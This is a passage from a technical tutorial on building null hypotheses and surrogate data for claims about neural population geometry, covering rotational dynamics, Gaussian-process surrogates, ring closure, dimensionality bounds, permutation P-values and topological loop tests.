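The test depends on close matching. For some settings of the tuning model, matching to 95% similarity occasionally gave P-values below 0.05, but matching to 99% did not. The test can also miss real dynamics. Michaels and colleagues point out that a dynamical system with the same phase in every condition would rotate but fail their test.

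Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, offered a simpler explanation for the rotations. They sorted the 218 neurons by the time of their peak activity, averaged over all 108 conditions, and found roughly the same order in individual conditions. They then averaged the early, middle and late thirds separately and plotted the three averages against each other. This produced curved paths much like those from jPCA, which hardly changed when they shuffled the conditions for each neuron.

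They also simulated neurons that each had a bump of activity whose height was random in each condition. The only structure was that each neuron peaked slightly after the one before it. jPCA found no rotation, because by default it subtracts the average over conditions from each neuron's response, and that average contained nearly all the structure. When they delayed the whole sequence in half of the conditions, jPCA produced circles. It produced no circles when all the neurons peaked together, even with the delays.

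Lebedev and colleagues argue that the subtraction is arbitrary, and that it may be the only reason the shuffled data of Michaels and colleagues showed no rotation. This objection has some force against plain shuffling, which can make the population's response nearly identical in every condition. It is weaker against full TME surrogates, which preserve the similarity between conditions, so the subtraction should remove about the same share of variance from them as from the data.

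Their main point still applies to TME. The two units in the example above form the simplest firing sequence, since one always peaks a quarter of a cycle before the other. Lebedev and colleagues used the same sine and cosine pair and found that jPCA produced circles once they shifted the pair's timing at random between conditions. These shifts correspond to the different phases φ in the example, where the real R² is 1 and the surrogates average 0.2. A firing sequence that starts at different times in different conditions can therefore pass a test against the full null, whatever causes the sequence.

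Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to map the recordings onto a circle and a figure of eight. Both fits also worked for conditions they had left out of the regression. Predicting new conditions is therefore weak evidence for a particular curve if the neurons respond similarly in all conditions.

### Rotations from feedback

In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) tested the mechanism more directly. They trained an artificial network to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network received signals about joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a 50-millisecond delay, and had to return the arm to its place when a load pushed it away. Sensory input drives this task, so under the standard interpretation of rotations, they should be absent.

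The network's activity still rotated. In its output layer, the rotation-only rule had an R² of 0.55, compared with a median of 0.27 for TME surrogates (P = 0.001). An unrestricted linear rule had an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.49. About half of each fit was therefore expected from the covariances, but the network's values were well above the null.

Kalidindi and colleagues then trained networks without recurrent connections, the links between units within a layer that would let the population sustain its own dynamics. Activity in these networks also rotated. In the original network, a linear decoder reconstructed the rotating activity from the sensory signals with an R² of 0.99. The feedback loop between the network and the arm can therefore produce rotations without a pattern generator inside the network.

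The same structure appeared in monkeys that held a position against sudden loads. For 553 motor cortex neurons pooled from several animals, the rotation-only rule had an R² of 0.41 (P < 0.001). Activity in somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, also rotated.

No circuit contains all 553 pooled neurons, so a significant result for the pooled population can't be evidence of connections within it. Lebedev and colleagues had warned that jPCA would find rotations in data combined from different monkeys. Neurons in separate brains can line up in a consistent sequence simply because the animals perform the same task. Pooling did not create the effect here, since most of the individual monkeys also showed clear rotations. In one monkey the test rejected the null (P = 0.003) even though the R² was only 0.21 and the paths were tangled, so a small P-value does not mean that rotation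 describes most of the activity.

More recent work has strengthened the link with firing sequences. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) analysed several datasets and found that a travelling wave, in which activity passes from one neuron to the next, consistently accounted for the rotations. A wave is enough to make the path curve within one condition. Whether the paths for different conditions turn together depends mostly on how much activity varies between conditions relative to how much it varies within them.

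Kuzmina and colleagues also list studies that found rotations in monkeys' visual cortex, in people listening to speech, and in motor areas during sleep and sedation. Such a widespread pattern is unlikely to be specific to generating movements.

The motor cortex data passed the test against the full null, so smoothness, correlations between neurons and similarity between reaches do not together account for how well one linear rule fits the data. The recordings contain a link between neurons, times and conditions that the marginal covariances leave out. The test does not identify the source of that link, which could be recurrent connections, sensory feedback or a sequence of inputs from elsewhere in the brain.

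Seely and colleagues found that only dynamical models matched motor cortex, but this does not settle the question either. Their comparison covered only models that existed in 2016, before the feedback networks of Kalidindi and colleagues. A cortex and an arm that continually affect each other also form a dynamical system, so evidence for dynamics does not show that the cortex generates them alone.

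### Later uses and small samples

TME surrogates are also useful as a baseline. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* aligned the neural activity of different animals to test whether they shared the same dynamics. Alignment finds the directions in which two sets of signals agree best, so it will find some agreement between any two smooth, low-dimensional recordings. The study also aligned TME surrogates to estimate how much agreement to expect from the covariances alone.

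Data and surrogates need identical treatment, including in any search for a good result. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* applied jPCA to activity during 30 finger-movement conditions and used a grid search to find periods of strong rotation. A researcher who tests the best period from such a search against surrogates needs to run the same search on each surrogate.

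Small arrays give unreliable results. Kalidindi and colleagues found that tests with TME were unreliable with fewer than 30 signals, so they did not use them on the six muscles of their simulated arm. When Michaels and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from the motor cortex data, their own test generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than eight conditions to detect the rotations. These thresholds apply to rotations in motor recordings and may differ for other claims. A language model has thousands of units, but a test on the days of the week would have only seven conditions, fewer than Michaels and colleagues' test generally needed.

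### The shape of condition means

A claim about the shape of condition means concerns the condition axis alone, and full TME surrogates preserve the covariance along that axis.

Suppose the twelve month means form a perfect ring. The array has two axes, months and units. The month patterns are one cycle of a cosine and one cycle of a sine, with equal eigenvalues, and there are two equally strong unit patterns. TME therefore multiplies each month's cosine and sine coordinates by a random 2 by 2 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. This matrix can stretch, squash, rotate or reflect the ring, but it can't reorder the months or add a dimension, so every surrogate is a closed ellipse in a plane with the months in calendar order. The test therefore has no power for the claim that the months form a closed, ordered loop in two dimensions.

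Roundness varies between surrogates. In the median surrogate, the ellipse is 3.7 times as long as it is wide, and the width is more than 90% of the length in only about one surrogate in 180. A perfect ring would be rounder than nearly all of them, so a test of roundness would reject the null.

That rejection would be misleading, because the test would also reject the null for thousands of units that are each an independent random mixture of one cosine and one sine. Their random deviations cancel, so they form an almost perfect ring even though the data have no further structure.

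The mistake comes from the estimate of the unit covariance. The units vary independently, but twelve means in a plane give the estimate only two nonzero eigenvalues. TME then treats the population as if it contained two independent units, which is too few for the random deviations to cancel. Twelve means that don't lie in a plane still give at most eleven nonzero eigenvalues, however many units the model has. The argument that surrogates closely match the data's Gram matrix when there are many independent units therefore doesn't hold for a table with only months and units.

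A third axis can supply the missing variation, for example if the researcher keeps the activity at several token positions instead of averaging over them. If the variance spreads evenly over 1,000 combinations of unit pattern and position pattern, the median ellipse is about 96% as wide as it is long, so the surrogates are almost perfect copies of the ring. Real condition means have small irregularities, so they will rarely stand out from the surrogates, and the test has little power to detect roundness too.

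Dropping the condition covariance would restore the differences between data and surrogates, but the surrogate months would no longer vary smoothly, as with shuffling. Surrogates drawn from a Gaussian process with a simple kernel vary smoothly and still differ from the data, because the kernel preserves only how quickly similarity falls with distance along the index.

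## Gaussian-process nulls for smooth variation in the input

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Drawing one function for each unit gives a random curve through activity space. The kernel sets how quickly activity changes with the input, and the curve is otherwise random. The researcher must choose the kernel and its length scale, and either choice can build the conclusion into the null hypothesis.

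### Building the surrogates

The usual starting point is the squared-exponential kernel,

g(x) = exp(−x²/(2λ²)),

where x is the separation between two index values and λ is the length scale. Similarity falls to 0.61 at a separation of λ and to 0.14 at 2λ. A surrogate for K conditions and d units takes six steps:

1. Choose a kernel and a length scale.
2. Compute the K by K kernel matrix C, whose entry for conditions r and s is g(r − s), and find a matrix A with AAᵀ = C.
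3. Fill a K by d matrix Z with independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each column of AZ is then one random smooth function.
4. Find a matrix B for which BᵀB is the unit covariance, and compute Y = AZB. This gives the units the right correlations.
5. Add noise that matches the noise in the data.
6. Subtract the column means, compute the test statistic, and repeat from step 3.

Before the noise and centring, Y has an expected Gram matrix proportional to C and an expected unit covariance proportional to BᵀB. This model is the product-form Gaussian of the previous section, with a simple kernel in place of the data's own covariance across conditions.

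The variation among surrogates depends on the participation ratio n of BᵀB, which acts as the number of independent units. The squared distance between two surrogate months has a standard deviation of √(2/n) times its mean, which is 10% of the mean for n = 200 and 100% for n = 2. A unit covariance estimated from the twelve month means of a perfect ring has n = 2, the same problem that affected tensor maximum-entropy surrogates. Estimating the covariance from thousands of individual activations gives many more directions, but the researcher must assume that units vary together across months as they do across sentences.

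The surrogates can also match the unit covariance of the means exactly. The researcher computes the principal components of AZ, keeps their patterns across the months, and replaces their variances and unit patterns with those of the data's components, pairing the two sets in order of variance. These surrogates keep most of their smoothness and can test the order, spacing and ends of the curve. Like any surrogates that match the unit covariance exactly, they cannot test the curve's dimensionality.

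Step 5 matters because each condition mean averages a limited number of inputs. If 100 sentences contain "April", the noise in April's mean has the covariance of the individual activations around that mean, divided by 100. The researcher should subtract the average noise covariance from the unit covariance before step 4, or the surrogates will include the noise twice.

### A length scale from the activations

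Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, estimate the length scale from the activity itself. They average the Gram matrix along each diagonal, which gives the average similarity at each separation, and fit a bell curve to the central peak. They set similarities at long range to zero if necessary, so that only local smoothness remains. (Their correlation length τ is √2 times the λ used here.)

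When fitting the null to the months, it is important to leave out long separations. December and January are eleven steps apart on an open scale, so their similarity is the evidence that the months form a closed ring. If that similarity influences the fit, the null hypothesis is based partly on the ring it is used to test.

Centring also affects the fit when the index covers only a few length scales. In a perfect ring of twelve months, neighbouring months have a similarity of cos 30° = 0.866 after centring. Reading λ from g(1) = 0.866 gives 1.9 months. But subtracting the surrogates' own column means reduces their variance, so at this length scale their neighbouring months would be too far apart relative to the size of the curve. Applying the same centring to the kernel matrix before comparing it with the data gives about 2.5 months.

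A fitted length scale makes the surrogates about as smooth as the data, so smoothness alone should not cause a rejection. But if a ring inside the network causes the smoothness, the surrogates reproduce part of the ring's effect. The same objection applies to Elsayed and Cunningham's primary features.

### A length scale from the inputs

The alternative is to set λ without looking at the activations. For a recording made while an animal watches a film, a researcher could set λ from how quickly the frames become dissimilar over time. The null hypothesis is then that activity varies randomly but as smoothly as the film. If a network averages its input over time, its activity will be smoother than these surrogates, and many statistics will reject the null whether or not the activity forms a ring. Such a rejection can be interesting, but it is evidence about how fast the activity changes, not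 about its shape.

Months have no obvious input scale, because "April" and "May" are two different words. Their co-occurrence in text could provide one, but Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence wraps around the year, so a kernel based on it already contains a ring. Surrogates from that kernel can test whether a model's ring differs from the ring expected from co-occurrence, but not whether the ring closes.

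A related null replaces the random functions with an untrained network. The researcher runs the real inputs through a network with the same architecture and random weights and records the activity, drawing new weights for each surrogate. In a wide layer with independent Gaussian weights, each unit is an independent random function of the input, so averages over units converge to a kernel set by the architecture.

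Suppose the inputs lie on a circle, like the direction of a moving bar written as (cos x, sin x). An untrained unit that sets negative values to zero responds with a random strength times max(0, cos(x − φ)), where φ is a random preferred direction. At unit strength, this response has a mean of 1/π and a mean square of 1/4, so its variance around the circle is 1/4 − 1/π² = 0.149. Its one-cycle component has amplitude 1/2 and variance 1/8. The first two principal components of a large untrained layer therefore hold 0.125/0.149, or 84%, of the variance, and they show the inputs as a ring in the correct order. A similar ring in a trained network would not be evidence that training produced it.

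The untrained network is a much weaker control when the inputs are words. Its embedding table, which converts each word to a vector, contains independent random vectors, so in many dimensions the twelve months are almost equally far apart, whether or not they are neighbours in the calendar. Any calendar-ordered ring in a trained model will therefore stand out from these surrogates, as it does from shuffled data. Rejecting this null shows that the order comes from training, which few people would doubt, but the order could still reflect only smoothness learned from text. A researcher can instead keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the later layers, which tests whether those layers add anything to the shape of the embeddings.

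### How sharply a random curve bends

With a squared-exponential kernel and many units, a random curve drawn from a Gaussian process bends more sharply than a circle of the same radius, so high curvature alone does not show structure. Researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of structure because they assume random activity would follow a simpler path.

Let f(x) be the position of the curve at index value x, and let R be its typical distance from the mean of the process. Near zero, the kernel expands as

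g(x) = 1 − x²/(2λ²) + x⁴/(8λ⁴) − …

The second and fourth derivatives of the kernel at zero give the average squared speed and acceleration:

|f′|² = R²/λ² and |f″|² = 3R²/λ⁴.

With many independent units, the random deviations cancel and every part of the curve has nearly these values. The speed is then constant, so the acceleration is perpendicular to the direction of travel and the curvature is

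|f″| / |f′|² = (√3 R/λ²) / (R²/λ²) = √3/R.

The length scale cancels because it affects only the speed along the curve. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so the null curve bends 1.73 times as sharply as the circle.

In many dimensions, the curve's distance from the centre is almost constant, so it lies close to a sphere of radius R. Staying on the sphere requires a curvature of 1/R towards the centre. The random functions also turn the curve sideways along the sphere, which adds a curvature of √2/R in a perpendicular direction. The total curvature is therefore √(1 + 2)/R = √3/R. A circle of radius R around the centre has no sideways turning, so its curvature is 1/R, the minimum for a curve on the sphere.

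Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, used the same curves, and their higher-dimensional equivalents, to find out how many random projections preserve the geometry of a smooth manifold. They showed that the directions of travel at two points a distance x apart form an angle θ with

cos θ = (1 − x²/λ²) exp(−x²/(2λ²)).

For small x, θ is about √3 x/λ, while the length of the curve between the points is Rx/λ. Dividing the angle by the length again gives √3/R. The formula also shows that the curve turns through a right angle after one length scale. The angle peaks at about 116 degrees and then returns towards a right angle, whereas on a circle the direction reverses completely after half a turn. In simulations of curves ten length scales long in 1,000 dimensions, the distances and angles matched the theory well, especially for nearby points.

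Path length is no better as evidence of structure. Over an interval of length L, the null curve has length RL/λ, so a test of path length mostly checks the choice of λ. Eklund and Hauberg (2019), in *Expected path length on random manifolds*, studied when this kind of average is reliable for smooth random functions in general. They replace the random speed of the curve with its root-mean-square speed. For a Gaussian process, the mean squared speed is the squared slope of the mean function plus the variance of the slope, summed over units. They show that the approximation is good when the data have many dimensions. With independent, equally variable units, it overestimates the average speed by 13% for two units but by only 0.25% for 100.

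#### Short curves and other kernels

The radius R is measured from the mean of the process, but researchers measure from the mean of their data. The difference is small for a curve many length scales long and large for the twelve months. With λ = 3 months, centring removes half the variance of the surrogates. A circle through three neighbouring months then has a curvature of 1.70/R, close to the theoretical 1.73/R, but this is only 1.20/R_c, where R_c is the root-mean-square distance of the twelve points from their centre. With λ = 6 months the curvature is 0.84/R_c, below the 1/R_c of a circle. With λ = 2.5 months, the length scale fitted to a perfect ring, the surrogates still curve about a quarter more than the ring.

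For any sufficiently smooth stationary kernel, the curvature is √m₄/(m₂R), where m₂ and m₄ are the variance-weighted averages of the squared and fourth powers of the curve's frequencies. Its minimum is 1/R, which occurs only if the curve contains a single frequency. The Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, a common choice for rougher functions, gives 3/R. Functions drawn with the exponential kernel exp(−|x|/λ) are not differentiable anywhere, so their curvature is undefined and an estimate from neighbouring points depends on the spacing between them. A researcher could therefore make almost any curve look unusually straight by choosing a rough enough kernel for the null.

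### Testing whether the ring closes

The periodic kernel from the earlier twelve-point example already makes December and January neighbours, so it can't be used to test whether the months form a closed loop. It can still be used to test other features, such as whether the months are unevenly spaced.

A squared-exponential kernel on an open scale from 1 to 12 can test it. Squared distance is proportional to 1 − g(x), so for λ = 3 months the ratio of the expected squared distance between December and January to that between neighbouring months is

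(1 − exp(−121/18)) / (1 − exp(−1/18)) = 0.9988/0.0540,

or about 18, compared with 1 for a closed, evenly spaced ring.

The expected ratio depends on the length scale and on noise. The last column of the table includes independent noise in each month's mean, with a variance equal to 5% of the variance of the random functions before centring.

| Length scale (months) | Expected ratio without noise | Expected ratio with 5% noise |
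|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 |
| 6 | 59 | 14 |
| 12 | 99 | 7.4 |

Noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it proportionally increases the small distances between neighbours most. In noise-free surrogates, the gap between December and January would therefore be too large relative to the other distances, and noisy data would look too well closed by comparison.

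The test also needs enough independent units. Suppose λ is 3 months, there is no noise, and the distances between neighbouring months stay at their expected value. The chance that a surrogate's December and January are at least as close as neighbouring months is then 5% with two independent units, 0.2% with five, and about 0.001% with ten. If the covariance between units is estimated from the ring itself and has n = 2, even a perfect ring would be only borderline significant.

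If the test rejects the null, December and January are closer than we would expect from smooth variation along an open scale. This supports closure, which could arise because the model represents the calendar as a cycle or because it represents something else that the two months share, such as winter weather or New Year celebrations. A few units that respond to the turn of the year could bring the ends together while the rest of the curve stays an ordinary random arch. Testing whether November and February, and other pairs across the join, are also unusually close would help distinguish a ring from a curve with two similar ends.

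### How many dimensions smoothness allows

Smoothness also limits how many dimensions activity can occupy, however many units a researcher records. Activity that changes slowly over a short range can turn in few new directions. Gao and colleagues used this limit to derive an upper bound on the participation ratio, and they call the bound neural task complexity.

The proof starts from the Gram matrix G. Its eigenvalues determine the participation ratio, which equals

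(Σᵣ Gᵣᵣ)² / Σᵣₛ Gᵣₛ².

Replacing all the entries along a diagonal with their average leaves the numerator unchanged but can only reduce the sum of squares in the denominator. The participation ratio therefore rises or stays the same. Setting the similarities at long range to zero has the same effect. The result is a stationary Gram matrix that contains only local smoothness, and its participation ratio is at least as high as that of the data. For a squared-exponential kernel over a range L that is much longer than λ, it is

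L/(√π λ) = 0.56 L/λ.

If activity depends on several variables, the bound is the product of the bounds for each.

Gao and colleagues tested the bound using recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys that reached in eight directions. The variables were reach direction and time within the reach, which lasted 600 milliseconds on average.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded units | 109 | 42 |
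| Upper bound from smoothness | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The activity has far fewer dimensions than units in both monkeys, but smoothness and a simple task explain most of that difference. For monkey H, discarding one or two thirds of the units hardly changed the dimensionality of short stretches of activity. Recording more neurons during the same task would therefore add few dimensions if the new neurons resembled the old ones.

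A Gaussian process has as many dimensions as the bound allows. Gao and colleagues simulated 1,000 independent units that varied smoothly over two circular variables, and the measured participation ratio was 26, equal to the bound. They also built a network whose activity changed quickly but had far fewer dimensions than its bound allowed, because its connections amplified only a few patterns. A dimensionality well below the bound can therefore be evidence of a constraint other than smoothness.

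They conclude that motor cortex activity is about as high-dimensional as the task and its smoothness allow. But the measured values are 68% and 53% of the bounds, so other constraints may also lower the dimensionality. Part of the gap comes from the limited number of units. With M independent units, a bound of D gives an expected participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/M), which is 9.6 for monkey H and 7.1 for monkey G. The measured values are still about 2.5 dimensions lower for each monkey. Correlations between units that the kernel doesn't imply could account for the rest.

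Surrogates that copy the unit covariance can't settle a claim about dimensionality. Gaussian-process surrogates with monkey H's unit covariance and a kernel at the bound would have only about four dimensions, fewer than the data, because the unit covariance concentrates the variance in some directions and random variation between the functions concentrates it further. The surrogates should instead have independent units, so that a rejection means the units are more correlated than smoothness requires.

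Dimensionality also does little to distinguish a ring of twelve months from the surrogates. At the fitted length scale of 2.5 months, surrogates with many independent units have a participation ratio of about 2.5, compared with 2 for a perfect ring. The closure ratio separates them much better, with an expected value of about 13 for the surrogates and 1 for the ring.

### Bell-shaped tuning

Ordinary neural codes can also give strongly curved manifolds. Many neurons have bell-shaped tuning, responding most to one preferred value of a variable, such as the orientation of a bar or an animal's location, and less to values further away. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) calculated how many principal components are needed to describe a population of neurons with identical tuning curves centred on different values.

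For one circular variable and a Gaussian tuning curve of width σ, measured as a fraction of the circle, about 0.44/σ components capture 95% of the variance (before subtracting the mean). That is about two components for σ = 0.2 and nine for σ = 0.05. The activity still forms a ring, because a single number specifies each point on it, but narrow tuning bends the ring through many dimensions. If σ is one twelfth of the circle, or one month if the circle is a year, the first two components hold 64% of the centred variance. Halving the width reduces this to 32%. Requiring the ring to lie close to a plane would therefore rule out many populations that encode a circular variable well.

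The number of components grows at least exponentially with the number of encoded variables. For eight variables and broad tuning, De and Chaudhuri calculate that more than 600,000 components are needed to explain 95% of the variance. The problem is milder for one or two variables with broad tuning, such as the direction an animal's head is facing.

A strongly curved manifold is compatible with a simple code, but a Gaussian process also produces one. If units have Gaussian tuning curves of width σ and evenly spaced preferred values, the inner product of the population's responses to two stimuli a distance x apart is proportional to exp(−x²/(4σ²)), a squared-exponential kernel with length scale √2σ. With enough units, random smooth functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel give the same Gram matrix as the tuning curves, so no test based on the shape of the condition means can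 distinguish the two.

The difference is in the individual units, since a tuned neuron has one peak and a random function can have several. For a squared-exponential kernel with length scale λ, the average number of peaks over a range L is √3L/(2πλ). Tuning curves one month wide correspond to a length scale of 1.4 months, so the matching random functions have about 2.3 peaks per year. Counting each unit's peaks could therefore reveal tuning that the shape of the ring can't, as long as the researcher first removes noise, which adds peaks.

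## Running the test and recognising a bad one

Even with a well-chosen null hypothesis, a test is sound only if the researcher picks a statistic that fits the claim, counts surrogates correctly, allows for correlated data points, and checks that the procedure works on data whose structure is known.

### A statistic for each claim

"The activity forms a ring" combines several claims, and each predicts a different measurement.

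| Claim | Statistic | Supports the claim if | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curve closes | Distance between the two ends of the index, divided by the distance between neighbours | Low | Using a kernel that already joins the ends |
| The centre is empty | Mean fourth power of the distance from the centre, divided by the squared mean of its square | Low | Treating successive moments as independent |
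| There is a persistent hole | Range of distances over which the longest-lived loop stays open | High | Comparing sets with different numbers of points |
| The activity has few intrinsic dimensions | Dimension estimated from distances to nearest neighbours | Low | Counting neighbours in time as neighbours in shape |
| Position on the curve predicts activity | Error in predicting points left out when fitting the curve | Low | Comparing with surrogates that are not smooth |

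Smoothness in a recording can inflate estimates of its intrinsic dimension, and this mistake is easy to miss. One common method divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the points fill d dimensions evenly, the logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d. In a smooth recording, however, the two nearest neighbours are usually the moments just before and just after, at almost equal distances, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimated dimension is far too high. Leaving out neighbours that are close in time avoids this.

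The researcher must choose the statistic, and whether a high or low value counts as evidence against the null hypothesis, before seeing the result. Schreiber and Schmitz therefore allow only information that the data and surrogates share, such as linear correlations, to guide the choice. A researcher with several recordings can use some to choose the statistic and the others to run the test. Schreiber and Schmitz also found it better to use a statistic that varies little between realisations of the same process, even if it is a poor estimate of the quantity it is named after.

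A search for the best projection is part of the statistic. Suppose a researcher looks through 20 independent planes and reports the one in which the data look most like a ring. If each surrogate gets only one plane, the chance that at least one real plane passes the 5% threshold when the null hypothesis is true is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Running the same search on every surrogate brings that chance back to 5%.

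### Ranks and P-values

If b of m surrogates have a statistic at least as extreme as the data's, the P-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The ones are added to include the real dataset in the count. With 19 surrogates, the real dataset has a one in 20 chance under the null hypothesis of being the most extreme in the predicted direction, so 19 are enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test allows either extreme, so it needs the 39 surrogates of the earlier example, where two ranks out of 40 make up the 5%. These are minimums, and a one-sided test with 999 surrogates has somewhat more power. It can reject the null hypothesis even if 49 surrogates are more extreme than the data.

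Many researchers use the more obvious estimate, b/m, but Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that it rejects true null hypotheses too often. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 20 surrogates, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%.

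Ranks are also safer than counting standard deviations from the surrogates' mean, because counting standard deviations assumes the statistic is Gaussian. The ring-or-disc ratio is skewed in small samples, and statistics that count holes can't fall below zero.

### Ring or disc

Suppose a researcher has 400 activations in a plane, centred on zero, and claims that they lie around a ring. The null hypothesis is a round Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. The statistic is again the fourth-power ratio,

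T = mean(r⁴) / mean(r²)²,

where r is a point's distance from the centre. As before, T is 2 for the Gaussian cloud and 1 for a perfect ring.

Real points scatter around the ring. Let the ring have radius 1 and add Gaussian noise with variance v along each axis. If a is the noise in the direction away from the centre and b is the noise at right angles to it, then

r² = 1 + 2a + a² + b².

Its mean is 1 + 2v. Squaring the expression and averaging gives 1 + 8v + 8v², so

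T = (1 + 8v + 8v²) / (1 + 2v)² = 2 − 1/(1 + 2v)².

With v = 0.5, this is 1.75. The ring contributes a share f = 1/(1 + 2v) of the variance in the plane, here one half, so the formula simplifies to T = 2 − f².

Whether 1.75 is unusually low depends on how much T varies between Gaussian clouds. Write u for r² divided by its true mean. In a large sample, the deviation of T from 2 is close to the average of u² − 4u + 2 over the points. In a Gaussian cloud, u follows an exponential distribution, so this polynomial has mean zero and mean square

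24 − 48 + 40 − 16 + 4 = 4,

so the standard deviation of T is about 2/√N for N independent points. For 400 points it is 0.1. The observed value is 2.5 standard deviations below 2, and fewer than one surrogate in 100 would be as low. The test rejects the Gaussian cloud.

### Correlated points

If the 400 activations come from successive moments, they may carry much less information. The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would give the same spread. When the statistic is close to an average of some quantity over the points, as here, the effective size is

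N / (1 + 2 Σ c(m)),

where c(m) is the correlation between values of that quantity m steps apart. Suppose each coordinate is Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.95 between successive moments that decays geometrically. The correlation of u² − 4u + 2 is then the fourth power of the coordinate's correlation, so c(1) is 0.81, and the 400 points are worth about 40.

The standard deviation rises to 2/√40, or 0.32, so 1.75 is now only 0.8 standard deviations below 2. About a quarter of surrogates would be as low, so the test doesn't reject. Effective sample size depends on the statistic as well as the dataset. For estimating the average position, the same recording is equivalent to only about ten independent points, because the coordinate's correlation decays more slowly than the fourth power of that correlation.

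A researcher doesn't have to calculate the effect of the correlation if the surrogates are as smooth as the data, because their spread already includes it. Surrogates with independent points would still have a spread of 0.1, which puts the 5% threshold near 1.84. That threshold is only half a true standard deviation below 2, so the test would reject a true null hypothesis about 30% of the time, or more once the skew is taken into account.

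The same mistake can happen in studies of how brain activity follows speech or music, which typically correlate a feature of the sound with its reconstruction from the brain signal. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares four ways of building the null distribution on the same data and finds that they give different significance levels. Random shuffling gave by far the narrowest distribution. Shuffling turns the feature into white noise, which hardly correlates with a smooth reconstruction, so real correlations look more significant than they are.

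### Loops that depend on the surrogate

Persistent homology links points that lie within a given distance of each other and fills in each triangle whose three sides are all linked. As that distance grows, a loop is born when links close around a gap and dies when triangles fill the gap. The loop's lifetime, the difference between the distances at which it is born and dies, measures how clear the hole is.

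For twelve evenly spaced months on a circle of radius 1, the loop is born at 0.52, the distance between neighbouring months. It dies at 1.73, when months four steps apart become linked and form triangles around the centre, so its lifetime is 1.21.

The smooth random functions on a ring from the earlier twelve-point example also form a loop. With many units, the loop is again born at the distance between points one step apart and dies at the distance between points four steps apart. These distances are 0.69 and 1.71 times the curve's root-mean-square radius, so the lifetime is 1.02 in the same units, or 84% of a perfect circle's.

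Whether the hole in these twelve points is significant depends on the surrogates. Shuffling each unit's values independently leaves the points almost equally far apart, so nearly all links appear at the same distance and no hole persists. The random curve's hole is therefore highly significant against these surrogates, but it is not unusual against surrogates drawn from the curve's own periodic kernel.

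Independent shuffling is common in topological studies of neural data. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* compared loops in the responses to rotated stimuli with the longest-lived loop in each of 1,000 such shuffles. A significant loop is good evidence that the neurons respond to the rotation in a coordinated way, but not that the loop exceeds what smooth responses to a circular stimulus would produce.

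A better control for recordings preserves the smoothness of each neuron's activity. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for studying continuous attractor networks, shifts each neuron's activity in time by a different random amount and wraps the end around to the start. It then reruns the whole analysis, including preprocessing. The shifts preserve each neuron's autocorrelation but destroy the covariance between neurons. For maps of activity across space, the toolkit permutes each neuron's values among the locations, which destroys the smoothness of the map. The toolkit can therefore test a claim about a torus against smooth surrogates in one analysis and jagged ones in the other.

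*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* describes the same difficulty for a claim that a neural representation stays stable over time. Correlations between neurons limit the directions in which a representation can change, and smoothness limits how fast it can change. Traditional shuffles preserve only one of these limits, so the researchers built surrogates that preserve both.

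### Significant loops in brain organoids

The most detailed recent example is a study of brain organoids, small pieces of cortical tissue grown in a dish. Bodnia, Basart and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity*, analysed 18 recordings of 25 to 197 units each. They treated each unit as a point, with strongly correlated units close together. Their statistic was the number of loops, averaged over all possible thresholds for linking units. A loop here is a pattern among units and doesn't mean that the activity vectors trace a ring.

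Each of the 100 surrogates preserved every unit's number of spikes and the total activity in every millisecond, but scrambled which units fired together. The recordings had more loops than the surrogates in 14 of 18 cases. The results for three of the recordings show that a P-value is a poor measure of the amount of structure.

| Recording | Units | Loop statistic, data | Loop statistic, surrogate median | Surrogates at least as high | Significant |
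|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO7 | 197 | 0.438 | 0 | 0 of 100 | Yes |
| O4 | 122 | 0.374 | 0.154 | 8 of 100 | No |
| MO12 | 44 | 0.0021 | 0 | 0 of 100 | Yes |

O4's loop statistic is almost 180 times MO12's, but only MO12's is significant. O4's recording lasted three minutes, and its surrogates also contain loops. MO12's surrogates contain almost none, so even a trace of loop structure is enough to reach significance.

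Bodnia and colleagues also explain why the surrogates in most of the longer recordings have no loops. The correlation between two surrogate units is close to the product of one number for each unit, and a correlation table of exactly that form has no loops at any threshold. A significant result therefore means that the real correlations do not reduce to such a product, which is a real finding but weak evidence for a claim about topology.

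A covariance-matched null would reverse all 14 verdicts. The loops come from the table of correlations between units, so surrogates that preserved this table exactly would contain the same loops. Which of the two nulls to use depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the correlations or look for structure beyond them.

Preprocessing also changed one result. After the researchers removed units that seemed to be duplicates of the same neuron, the recording MO11 had 28 units left, and its loops were not significant. Under a second rule for finding duplicates, 66 units remained and the loops exceeded those of all 19 surrogates in that comparison.

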